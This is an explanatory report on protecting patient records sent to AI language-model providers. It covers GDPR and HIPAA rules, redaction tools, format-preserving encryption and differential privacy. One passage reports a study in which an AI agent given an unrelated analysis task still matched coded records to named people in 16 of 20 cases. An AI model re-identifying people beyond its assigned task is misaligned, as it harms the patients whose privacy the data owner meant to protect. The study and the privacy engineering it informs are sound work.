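If the data leaves the European Economic Area (EEA), the clinic also needs a basis for the transfer. The simplest is a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. In 2023 the Commission made such a decision for American companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so the clinic should check that its provider is a member and that the decision is still in force. Otherwise it can use the Commission's standard contract clauses, after assessing whether the destination's laws would let the authorities override them. Even if the data is stored in the EEA, giving staff outside the EEA access to it can count as a transfer.

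### The guidelines that the judgment overtook

In January 2025, eight months before the judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the EDPB considered coded data still personal if someone could attribute it to an individual using additional information. The guidelines also advise organisations to decide whom they want to prevent from identifying people, and to deal with quasi-identifiers as well as names. That advice remains useful for the clinic even if the legal definition changes.

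The EDPB, which supported the EDPS in court, warned that if coded data stopped being personal whenever it reached someone without the key, organisations could share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction. The Court answered that the data becomes personal again if it reaches someone who can identify the people it describes.

The EDPB has been revising the guidelines since the judgment. It held an event for 115 participants in December 2025 to gather views (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, 2026). It doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

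The EDPB's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), does follow the Court. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026 and the EDPB could still change it, but it is probably the better guide to the regulators' thinking for a clinic deciding what to do now.

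### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus reform package. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it could reasonably be expected to use, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce zmiany RODO. Po pseudonimizacji nie będzie ochrony* (2026).

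This resembles the Court's test, but under the proposal, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. A gateway that couldn't identify Mary could therefore treat her coded row as outside the GDPR, even if it was forwarding the row to a provider that could identify her. Under the Court's reasoning, that transfer would involve personal data.

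The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said conflicted with the Court's case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Businesses, on the other side, reasonably argued that the duties attached to a dataset should be lighter if there is little or no risk that anyone will identify the people in it (MLex, 2026). The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, replied that people's dignity and autonomy need protection even when an organisation has coded their data.

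The opponents have been winning. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, said the reform shouldn't touch the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the current definition and add an amendment on pseudonymisation standards (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Council still has to negotiate the final text with Parliament, so the current definition, as the Court interpreted it, applies for now.

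### The American approach

The main US privacy rules for patient records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). They apply to most clinics and hospitals, to health insurers, and to companies that handle records for them. They wouldn't apply to an agency running a flood-relief programme.

An American clinic can send Mary's full row, including her name, to a company that needs it to provide a service, if the company signs a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the company may use the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the agreement ends. A tool vendor that passes patient rows to a model provider needs such an agreement with the provider too. The clinic must generally still limit what it sends to the minimum necessary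 for the job.

A clinic without an agreement can de-identify the records first. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose is legal rather than technical, because de-identifying the data takes it outside the rules. HIPAA allows two methods.

Safe Harbor requires the clinic to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, photographs of faces and any other unique identifying code. The clinic must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

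Places smaller than a state have to go, although a clinic can usually keep the first three digits of a US ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. That exception doesn't fit the four-digit Australian postcodes in the example, so the whole column goes. For dates directly related to a patient, such as birth, admission or death, only the year can stay. Even the year of birth has to go if it shows that the patient is over 89, and the clinic can write "90 or older" instead. Peter Walsh, the oldest of the five, was born in 1952, so all the years stay:

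| Row | Year of birth | Sex | Diagnosis | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1961 | F | **type 2 diabets** | 71.0 |
| 2 | 1974 | M | asthma | 84.5 |
| 3 | 1988 | F | hypertension | 62.3 |
| 4 | 1952 | M | type 2 diabetes | 90.2 |
| 5 | 1995 | F | migraine | **710** |

Of the five problems in the original table, only the misspelt diagnosis and the impossible weight remain. The hyphenated phone number, the short postcode and the odd date format are gone, so a model couldn't write code to fix them. The clinic also had to find the year in each date format before sending anything, which is part of the work it wanted the model to do.

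Safe Harbor allows codes if the clinic doesn't derive them from information about the patient and doesn't disclose how to reverse them. "P-417" would qualify if the clinic assigned it at random, but a code made by scrambling Mary's phone number wouldn't.

The alternative, Expert Determination, is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical expertise must determine that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the reasons. An expert might approve a sample in which the clinic had moved each patient's dates by a secret, random number of days. The model would then receive the mixed date formats without anyone's real birthday. Like the Court's test, Expert Determination depends on who will receive the data and what else they can find out.

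HIPAA and the GDPR differ most over the clinic's own copy of a de-identified table. Once an American clinic has properly de-identified a table, HIPAA's privacy rules no longer restrict its use, even though the clinic still has the original records. A Belgian clinic with the same table could use its original records to match the woman born in 1961 who weighs 71.0 kg to Mary Okafor in seconds, so under the GDPR the table would still be personal data for that clinic.

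## Finding and replacing identifiers: Presidio, OpenAI's Privacy Filter and Salesforce's masking

HIPAA's Safe Harbor method removed so much from the clinic's table that three of the table's five errors disappeared too. Redaction removes less because software on the clinic's own computers finds each identifier and replaces it with a label or an invented value, and the rest of the row goes to the model unchanged.

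Guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, or LBNL, describes the usual cycle. The software detects the identifiers, swaps each one for a placeholder and sends the sanitised text. If the user needs the real values back, the software puts them into the model's answer. For that it keeps a mapping, a list of which placeholder stands for which value. LBNL advises holding the mapping in memory or in a secure local store, and never sending it to the model. Mary Okafor's row might leave the clinic like this:

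```
[PERSON_1];03/04/1961;F;3056;[PHONE_1];type 2 diabets;71.0
```

If the model replies that the diagnosis for [PERSON_1] should be "type 2 diabetes", the software looks up the placeholder and corrects Mary's record.

### How Presidio finds an identifier

Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, combines several ways of finding identifiers. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the methods each detector uses.

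The simplest way to find an identifier is to match a pattern. Credit card numbers have 12 to 19 digits, so Presidio looks for strings of that length. Many other numbers are just as long, so it also checks that the last digit, the checksum, matches the one calculated from the others. Nine in ten random strings of digits fail this test.

Presidio also uses checksums for Australian Medicare numbers, so it could miss some in a table full of errors. If a receptionist mistyped one digit of Mary's number, it would probably fail the checksum and Presidio might leave it in place, even though nearly all of its digits are right.

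Names follow no pattern, so Microsoft's Presidio finds them with a named-entity model, a program trained on labelled text to pick out people, places and organisations. Presidio gives each detection a confidence score and raises it when related words, such as "phone" or "call", appear nearby.

Users can add detectors for identifiers that Presidio doesn't cover, such as the clinic's own patient numbers. They can also supply a "deny list" of terms that Presidio should always treat as personal. The clinic could use the names in its "Name" column. Presidio could then find "Mary Okafor" in a column of doctors' notes however unusual her name was, though it could still miss "Mrs Okafor" or the misspelling "Mary Okafro".

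Presidio can also work with Microsoft's online detection services. They may find more identifiers, but the clinic would have to send them the unredacted text, so another company would receive it.

Microsoft warns that Presidio isn't guaranteed to find every identifier. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), whose teams have used Presidio with language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules, also says it isn't foolproof.

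### How Privacy Filter works and how it scored

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model released in April 2026, relies more on context. With 1.5 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser. OpenAI (2025) described using a tool of the same name to mask personal details in its training data.

Privacy Filter labels every token of the input in a single pass, whereas most language models generate text one token at a time (OpenAI, 2026). It detects eight kinds of identifier: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates the probability that the token begins, continues or ends an identifier, is a whole identifier by itself, or isn't part of one. A second step then picks the most likely consistent sequence of labels, so that, for example, no token is labelled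 as the end of a phone number unless an earlier one is labelled as its beginning. Users can adjust this step to mask more text, but it will then also mask more by mistake.

OpenAI tested the model on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented texts with labelled personal details. The model found 98% of those details (its recall), and 94% of the text it masked was personal (its precision).

Those figures count tokens. A phone number usually takes up several tokens, so the model can get most of them right and still leave part of the number showing. When OpenAI counted whole identifiers instead, a score that combines recall and precision fell from 96.0% to 92.6%.

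Recall was lower, at 79.5%, on a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, partly because the account numbers had unusual formats. It rose to 96% after OpenAI trained the model on a tenth of the training examples.

Steele (2026), in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, tested the model on more than 500 documents of the kinds that companies redact, and found recall of 38% on health records and 10% on web pages. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a rival redactor and trains it on similar documents, so the comparison favours the rival. The low scores are still a reason not to rely on the 98% figure. When Steele made Privacy Filter more sensitive and ran it on four short examples, it found 14 of the 15 identifiers but marked five times as much text as before, and it labelled the word "please" as a person's name.

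OpenAI states that Privacy Filter doesn't guarantee anonymity. It warns that the model may miss identifiers such as uncommon names, names that follow regional customs, and initials, and it recommends keeping human review for medical records.

### What 98% recall means for 200 rows

Suppose a cleaning job sends 200 of the clinic's rows, with 200 names and 200 phone numbers. If the redactor has a 98% chance of catching each of these 400 identifiers, it misses 8 on average. The chance that it misses none is

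0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, which is one job in roughly 3,200. To have a 95% chance of missing none, the clinic would need a redactor with 99.987% recall, or one miss in about 7,800 identifiers.

The calculation treats each miss as independent, but misses in a table are likely to come in groups. If a detector doesn't recognise one phone number with hyphens, it will probably miss the other hyphenated numbers too. The clinic would then have more jobs with no misses than the calculation predicts, and some with dozens.

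Precision matters as well. A redactor that finds 392 of the 400 identifiers with 94% precision also masks about 25 things that aren't identifiers. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of a ten-digit order number that looks like an American phone number. The software masks it, so the model can't properly summarise the order.

LBNL recommends labelling a representative set of data by hand, measuring recall on it, and repeating the test after every update. Even a perfect result on a small test leaves some doubt. A redactor that misses 0.75% of identifiers has about a 5% chance of catching all 400 in a test, but would miss three in an average job.

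### Why a single cell is harder than a sentence

In a letter, the words around a phone number usually show what it is. A table cell may contain only the digits, and OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter makes mistakes when context is limited, "especially in short sequences". It measured the effect by giving the model invented identifiers alone, after a clue ("This is my home landline number: ...") and before one ("... is my home landline number"). These are the recall figures for five kinds:

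| Identifier | Value alone | Clue before the value | Clue after the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Private date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |

If these figures held and the clinic passed its cells to the model one at a time, the model would miss about 136 of the 200 phone numbers and 23 of the 200 names. If the tool put the column heading before each value, as in "Phone: 0491 570 006", the model would miss about 16 phone numbers and one name. OpenAI didn't test table rows, where neighbouring cells give some context, so the number missed in whole rows would probably fall between these figures.

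Putting the heading only at the top of the sample would help much less. In each of Privacy Filter's eight layers, a token can use information from at most 128 tokens on either side, so information can travel about 1,000 tokens through all eight. A 200-row sample of the clinic's table would run to several thousand tokens, so most of the phone numbers would be too far from the heading for it to help.

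A safer method for tables is to mask by column. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two kinds of masking in the company's customer-management software. One looks for patterns in the text, and the other uses the labels the customer has given each field. If the phone field is labelled sensitive, the software can mask whatever is in it. The clinic could do the same with its "Name" and "Phone" columns and wouldn't need to detect names or phone numbers there.

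The clinic would still need a detector for identifiers in the wrong place. A receptionist may have typed "asthma, ring daughter on 0491 570 156" in the diagnosis column, and the flood-relief spreadsheet apparently had whole columns of written comments. No tool has probably been designed for this. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts, all meant for general chatbot use.

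### When redaction hides the errors

Helen Tran's phone number, 0491-570-157, has hyphens where the others have spaces. If the clinic replaces every number with [PHONE], the model receives five identical labels and can't detect the difference. Perfect recall makes this worse because it hides every example of the inconsistent formatting the clinic wants the model to fix.

An imperfect detector may leave some real patients' phone numbers visible. In another of OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was 63% for identifiers with extra or unusual spacing, so the messiest phone numbers in a table may be the most likely to reach the provider.

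The choice of replacement makes a large difference to what the model can do:

| Replacement | Mary's phone | Helen's phone | What the model can still detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0491 570 006 | 0491-570-157 | Formats and repeated numbers |
| Label | [PHONE] | [PHONE] | Only that each cell has a number |
| Consistent code | [PHONE_1] | [PHONE_2] | Repeated numbers, if written identically |
| Realistic substitute in a standard format | 0491 570 313 | 0491 570 110 | Repeated numbers, if the software reuses substitutes |
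| Realistic substitute that copies the format | 0491 570 313 | 0491-570-110 | Formats, and repeated numbers if the software reuses substitutes |

Consistent codes suit jobs that depend on which rows belong together. LBNL's sample program gives each distinct value a random code and reuses that code whenever the value appears again. It matches only identical values, so "Mary Okafor" and "M. Okafor" get unrelated codes, which hide the names' similarity from a model looking for duplicate patients. If the clinic reuses the codes from week to week, the provider can also link Mary's rows across jobs without her name. Generating new codes for each job prevents this.

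Dataiku, a data-analysis software company, uses realistic substitutes in its free Kiji Privacy Proxy. The program sits between the user's software and the provider, replaces identifiers with dummy values, and restores the originals in the answer. Dataiku claims a combined score of 94% for detection. Realistic substitutes also help hide names that the detector misses. A thief would easily spot a real "Daniel Reyes" in a column of [PERSON] labels but would struggle to pick it out among 199 invented names. However, the clinic's own staff would also find the leak harder to spot.

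The clinic needs substitute phone numbers that copy the original's spaces, hyphens and length. Substitute birth dates can copy the original's format too, with some care. Helen's date, 17/09/1988, shows that the day comes first, so its substitute needs a day above 12. The clinic therefore has to know something about the errors to preserve them, and may miss kinds it didn't expect. Format-preserving encryption, covered in the next section, keeps the length and type of characters automatically.

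### Why restoring the values can undo the cleaning

Restoration works well when the model leaves the placeholder unchanged and edits something else in the row, as with Mary's diagnosis, but it fails when the placeholder stands for the value that needs cleaning.

Suppose the clinic replaces Helen's phone number with an invented one, 0491-570-110, and the model corrects its format to 0491 570 110. LBNL's sample program restores values by searching the answer for the exact placeholder, so it wouldn't find the hyphenated version and would leave the invented number in Helen's record. If the model returned the placeholder unchanged, the program would restore Helen's real number, but with the hyphens still in it.

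Code generation avoids this problem. The model writes a program that replaces hyphens with spaces, and the clinic runs it on the real table. The clinic doesn't need to convert any substitutes back, so it can delete the mapping as soon as it has sent the sample. It only needs to check whether the program contains a particular substitute, for instance in a list of special cases, because that line would do nothing on the real data.

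Redaction therefore works best with tools that send a few rows and get code back. It works for row-by-row cleaning only if the errors are in columns that the clinic doesn't mask.

### What a redacted row still gives away

After redaction, Mary's row still contains her birth date, sex and postcode. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that these three details were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

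The postcode of 25,000 people from the first section gives a similar result. There are about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex. If residents are spread evenly across them, the chance that none of the other 24,999 has Mary's combination is

(1 − 1/58,000)²⁴⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.65

so about 65% of residents are unique. If the clinic sends only the year of birth, the number of combinations drops to 160, and Mary shares hers with about 155 other people.

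A common measure of this protection is k-anonymity, which Sweeney helped develop. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. In the clinic's table, k is 1 because all five patients have different birth dates. If the clinic removed the birth dates and postcodes and left sex as the only quasi-identifier, k would be 2, because the table has three women and two men.

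Even a high k can leave sensitive information exposed. If ten women share a combination and all ten have diabetes, anyone who knows that Mary is among them learns that she has diabetes. Raising k can also remove the errors that the model is meant to fix, as Safe Harbor did.

### Matching records with language models

Even if Mary's combination is unique, someone still has to match it against another source to learn her name. This used to take time and expertise, but several studies from 2026 suggest that language models now do much of the matching.

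Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, ran the test whose data most resembles a table of patients. They used film ratings that Netflix had released without names, in groups of 1,000 users. For each user they took between two and eight dated ratings, then changed half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. An AI agent, given only general instructions in plain English, had to work out which of the 1,000 users the ratings came from.

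Given two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right user 79% of the time. A matching program that experts designed for this data was right 56% to 60% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, and its results varied widely between groups. Given eight ratings, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

A hospital table with a row for each visit has much the same structure. A neighbour who remembers roughly when Mary made two hospital visits, and which department she went to, has about as much information as the agent had. Both models in the experiment are also more than a year old.

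In a separate test, Ko and colleagues gave agents one set of records without names, a second set with names, and an ordinary analysis task that didn't involve identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Data-preparation tools often have to merge tables, so a tool that received a coded patient list and a named mailing list might connect them even if nobody asked it to.

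Other studies tested agents that can search the web. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. People who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most, and a row with a birth date and a weight gives an agent much less to search for than years of forum posts.

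The risk is greater for free text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people. They took a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one of their models had already identified the person, then used Presidio to mask the names. At least one model could still name the person in 85% of the sample. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years. The figure would be lower for patients' notes, because the sample contained only people the models could already identify, all of whom had a public presence online.

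Replacing the telling details with false ones worked better than masking with Presidio. It cut the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%, compared with 62% after masking. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. A model that often handles dirty data may also treat the clinic's false values as errors.

In medical text, the details that help an attacker can also be the ones the task needs. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, simulated an attack on patient descriptions from American medical licensing questions. The attacker had three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and looked for the closest match. A model then judged how much of the original record the attacker could learn from that match. The share was about 85% for the original text and 74% after Microsoft's online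 redaction service had removed the identifiers.

Much of the 74% consists of symptoms and test results, which the service isn't meant to remove. Because those details stayed in the text, redaction hardly affected the task. A small model answered 69% of the questions correctly with the original descriptions, 67% with the redacted ones, and 44% with no description at all. Stronger methods reduced what the attacker could learn to about 45%, but accuracy also dropped, to 62%.

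### Why Salesforce turned off masking for its agents

By contrast, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, disabled masking for Agentforce, its product in which AI agents look up records and carry out tasks. The masking system replaces the name of the first person mentioned in a prompt with `<Person_0>`, for example, and restores the name in the answer. Salesforce kept it for features such as suggested replies to customers.

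Salesforce says masking slowed the agents down and interfered with how they plan and act. Many customers had also reported less accurate answers. Salesforce's example is an agent asked to find accounts similar to a particular customer's, which it can't do if masking has hidden that customer's details. The article is undated and gives the decision's date only as "last year", but the decision can't be much earlier than October 2024, when Agentforce launched.

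Instead of masking, Salesforce relied on zero-retention agreements with the model providers, and on controls that let customers restrict what an agent can do and which data it can access. It also planned to offer Claude models through Amazon Bedrock within its own secure network. Its customers may not realise that masking is off. Härtfelder's article *Salesforce*, on the German news site heise, describes Salesforce's security system for agents as removing personal data before outside models receive it, but Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* says that masking is "currently disabled for Agentforce".

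Salesforce published no figures for the delay or the loss of accuracy. Dataiku claims that its own proxy adds less than 100 milliseconds to most requests. At that rate, a cleaning job with twenty calls would take up to two seconds longer, which hardly matters when nobody is waiting for a reply. Masking may cause a bigger practical problem for long prompts. According to Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, it limits every model to 65,536 tokens, even those that can normally handle more.

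The loss of accuracy probably depends on the task. In Xin and colleagues' test it was only two percentage points, because a patient's name doesn't help answer a medical question. But an agent searching for a particular customer or a tool that fixes the format of phone numbers needs the actual identifying details.

Salesforce's replacements for masking also protect against different risks than masking does. Zero retention didn't stop the intruders that Dragos caught in 2026, because the real values still reached the hosting companies. With masking on, the intruders would have found placeholders instead of any values the detector had identified.

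## Encrypting and perturbing values: the Preempt system

Labels such as [PHONE] hide errors as well as identifiers. If the clinic replaced every weight with [WEIGHT], the model couldn't find a weight mistakenly recorded as 710 kg. Preempt, a program by researchers in the United States and Canada, changes sensitive values in ways meant to preserve the features the model needs.

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Prϵϵmpt*, divide those values by how the model uses them. They assume that only the format of a name, phone number or passport number affects the answer, so Preempt encrypts each of these values into another of the same format. The size of an age, a sum of money or a medical measurement matters, so Preempt adds random noise to the number. Mary Okafor's 71.0 kg might become 76.4 kg, a wrong but plausible weight.

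Preempt runs on the user's computer or on a server that an organisation's staff share, and it treats the model as the adversary. It uses a detector, like those in the previous section, to find and label the values, then encrypts or perturbs each one. When the answer comes back, Preempt runs the detector again and decrypts the names and numbers. It can't remove the noise from the perturbed values, because it keeps no record of how much it added.

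Decryption needs only a secret key, so the clinic doesn't have to store a mapping like LBNL's. But the clinic could delete a mapping after each job, while Preempt uses the same key for all of a user's sessions. Someone who stole that key could decrypt the phone numbers in years of stolen prompts.

Preempt covers only values that are sensitive by themselves. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give "My neighbor is in an abusive marriage" as an example of what it misses, because no single word in it is private. Preempt would probably also send the clinic's diagnoses unchanged.

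### Encrypting a phone number

Ordinary encryption turns a phone number into random-looking bytes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether this affects a model's answers, using 31 questions about details in short texts. GPT-4 got all 31 right with format-preserving encryption, after the real values were restored in its answers. It got 22 right with ordinary encryption and 24 with random substitutes of the wrong length, such as an eight-digit ZIP code.

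Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, set out a method called FF1. Their document is a draft revision of the standard published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FF1 could encrypt Mary's number, 0491 570 006, like this:

1. The software sets the spaces aside and splits the ten digits into two halves, 04915 and 70006.
2. It feeds the right half, the round number and the secret key into a calculation built on AES, a standard cipher. The result is a large number that nobody can predict without the key.
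3. It adds that number to the left half and keeps the last five digits. If the number ended in 97300, the new half would be 02215.
4. It swaps the halves, giving 70006 and 02215, and starts the next round.
5. After ten rounds it joins the halves and puts the spaces back.

Anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards, subtracting instead of adding.

Encryption would leave the hyphens in Helen Tran's mobile number in place, so 0491-570-157 might become 7306-218-945. The model could still write code to replace hyphens with spaces, but it couldn't check that a mobile number starts with 04 unless the clinic encrypted only the last eight digits.

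### The US standard

NIST approved two methods, FF1 and FF3, in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2016), which it still listed as final in April 2026. Researchers have since found attacks on both methods that work when the domain (the set of possible inputs) is small. The standard requires a domain of at least 100 values and recommends a million.

The draft that Dworkin and Mouha published in February 2025 makes the minimum of one million possible values compulsory. It also drops FF3 because of a further weakness that doesn't affect FF1. Comments closed that April, but NIST's page still showed no final version in March 2026. In its *Comments on NIST 800-38G* (2025), the telecoms company Ericsson pointed out that dropping FF3 leaves FF1 as the only approved method, and urged NIST to hold a competition to find others.

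Preempt's experiments used FF3. A clinic that adopts the program should check which method its copy uses, and switch to FF1 if necessary.

### Columns with too few possible values

A minimum of one million possible values rules out most of the clinic's columns. There are only 10,000 four-digit postcodes and about 29,000 birth dates in eighty years. The five-digit ZIP codes encrypted in Preempt's own tests are also below the minimum, with at most 100,000 values.

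Small domains make guessing easier. Dworkin and Mouha calculate that a thousand guesses at a nine-digit US social security number have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. For a four-digit postcode, the chance is one in ten.

An attacker may also already know the original values behind some of the codes. If the provider kept last month's unencrypted table, it could match some patients and learn which code stands for which postcode. It could soon have most of the postcodes around the clinic, but never more than a tiny share of all ten-digit phone numbers. For a domain of a million values, Dworkin and Mouha estimate that recovering one FF1 value takes at least 2⁷⁷ items of data, far more than an attacker could collect.

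Preempt has only just enough possible names to meet the minimum. The program numbers lists of 1,000 European first names and 1,000 surnames from 000 to 999, joins a person's two numbers and encrypts the six digits. If a name isn't on the lists, as Okafor may well not be, the program replaces an entry at the end with it. Preempt then needs the altered list as well as the key to restore the name, which weakens the claim that it stores nothing between sessions.

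### Repeated values

With the same key and settings, format-preserving encryption always turns the same input into the same output. Suppose a clinic in postcode 3056 encrypts the postcodes of 1,000 patients, 400 of whom live in 3056. One encrypted postcode will appear 400 times, and anyone who knows where the clinic is can guess that this one stands for 3056.

This is frequency analysis, a very old way of breaking codes. In *Inference Attacks Against Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) tried it and related attacks on real patient data from 200 US hospitals, using only the encrypted columns and public information. According to CIO's *Even encrypted medical record databases leak information*, they recovered patients' sex, race, age and admission details, and advised against using such systems for medical records. A post by one of the researchers, *Attacking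 Encrypted Database Systems* (2015), lists Microsoft SQL Server 2016's Always Encrypted feature and a Google demonstration called Encrypted BigQuery among the systems at risk.

Some of their attacks relied on encryption that also preserves order, which FF1 doesn't do. Repetition alone is enough for the postcode example, though.

The usual defence is a tweak, an extra input that needn't be secret but changes the result. If the clinq used each patient's record number as the tweak, two neighbours' postcodes would almost certainly get different codes. The encrypted data would then no longer show the model that the neighbours share a postcode, or that two rows with different record numbers contain the same phone number, and removing duplicates depends on that information.

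Because Preempt uses a single key, Mary gets the same false phone number every week, so the provider can also link jobs, as it can with reused codes. If the model returns only code, the clinic can use a new key for each job and then destroy it.

### Differential privacy and its metric version

For the weights, Preempt uses a form of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set O of possible outputs,

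Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

Preempt adds noise to each value before it leaves the computer, so x and x′ can be any two values the cell might hold. To make a 40 kg patient and a 200 kg patient hard to tell apart at ε = 1, the clinic would need noise with a scale of 160 kg, which would make the weight column useless.

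The metric version asks for less protection between values that are further apart:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here d is the distance between the two inputs, in this case in kilograms. In the published version of their paper (2026), Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give a rule for setting ε. The user divides an ordinary ε by the largest difference to protect, so an ε of 1 for differences of up to 10 kg becomes 0.1 per kilogram. Any result is then at most 1.22 times as likely for a patient who weighs 73 kg as for one who weighs 71 kg, and at most 2.72 times as likely for a patient who weighs 81 kg as for one who weighs 71 kg.

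### What the guarantee covers

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define privacy through a game in which an attacker chooses two prompts with the same structure, Preempt sanitises one at random, and the attacker guesses which. When the values are encrypted, the attacker should do hardly better than chance. The game excludes pairs that differ in what the method openly reveals, such as the length of a value, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who counts repeated encrypted values.

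For noisy values, the published theorem gives no guarantee as printed. It limits the attacker's advantage, which runs from 0 for blind guessing to 1 for certainty, to e^(lε) plus a negligible amount, where l is the largest difference between the paired values. That limit is never below 1, the highest advantage possible.

The definition itself does imply a useful limit. For a single value, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most

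e^(εd) / (1 + e^(εd))

At 0.1 per kilogram, this comes to 55% for two weights 2 kg apart, 73% for 10 kg and 88% for 20 kg. An observer can still learn roughly how heavy Mary is, but not whether she weighs 71 or 73 kg. This assumes that the detector found the value.

### Adding noise to the weight column

A common way to meet the metric definition is to add Laplace noise, in which larger errors are exponentially rarer. Its scale is 1/ε, or 10 kg here. Half of the errors are smaller than 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 kg, and one in twenty is larger than 30 kg. One possible draw for the clinic's five patients would be:

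| Patient | Real weight (kg) | Noise (kg) | Weight sent (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Okafor | 71.0 | +5.4 | 76.4 |
| Daniel Reyes | 84.5 | −3.3 | 81.2 |
| Helen Tran | 62.3 | −13.4 | 48.9 |
| Peter Walsh | 90.2 | +2.6 | 92.8 |
| Aisha Karimi | 710 | −7.3 | 702.7 |

Aisha's weight still looks wrong. The model could write code that divides any weight above 300 by ten, which would return 71.0 on the real table. If the model corrected the row directly, it would return 70.27, and the clinic could not recover the right figure.

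The noise hides small errors. Suppose two rows for the same visit list Mary's weight as 71 kg and 73 kg. The noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 20 kg, so the model can't detect the discrepancy. It may also report discrepancies that don't exist, because two identical weights would differ by more than 2 kg about nine times in ten after noise is added.

Preempt's method is noisier than this. It picks from a fixed list of possible outputs, and its formula uses only half of ε to stay within the guarantee. With a long list of whole-kilogram values, the typical error is about twice as large, roughly 14 kg.

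Preempt also divides ε equally among all the numeric values in a prompt, which is a serious problem for tables. With 200 weights and a total ε of 0.1, each weight gets 0.0005, and even plain Laplace noise would have a scale of 2,000 kg, too large for anyone to pick out the 710. The division is meant for linked numbers about one person, such as a monthly and a yearly salary. In a table with one weight per patient, the clinic could reasonably give each patient the full 0.1, but it would have to change Preempt's default.

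### Sending the same weight every week

If the clinic sends Mary's weight again with fresh noise, the ε values add up. After 52 weekly jobs at 0.1 per kilogram, the total is 5.2 per kilogram. The results could then be up to about 33,000 times as likely if she weighs 73 kg as if she weighs 71 kg, compared with at most 1.22 times after one job.

An attacker could exploit this by averaging the weights. The noise in one weight has a standard deviation of about 14 kg, but averaging 52 of them reduces that to about 2 kg. The attacker would need to know which 52 weights are Mary's, but could identify them by her encrypted phone number, which doesn't change.

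Preempt sets its ε separately for each session and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can't stop the total ε from growing. The clinic can avoid this by adding noise once, saving the noisy column and sending the same figures each time. A tool that resends an earlier conversation reveals nothing new about the weights, because it repeats the same noisy figures.

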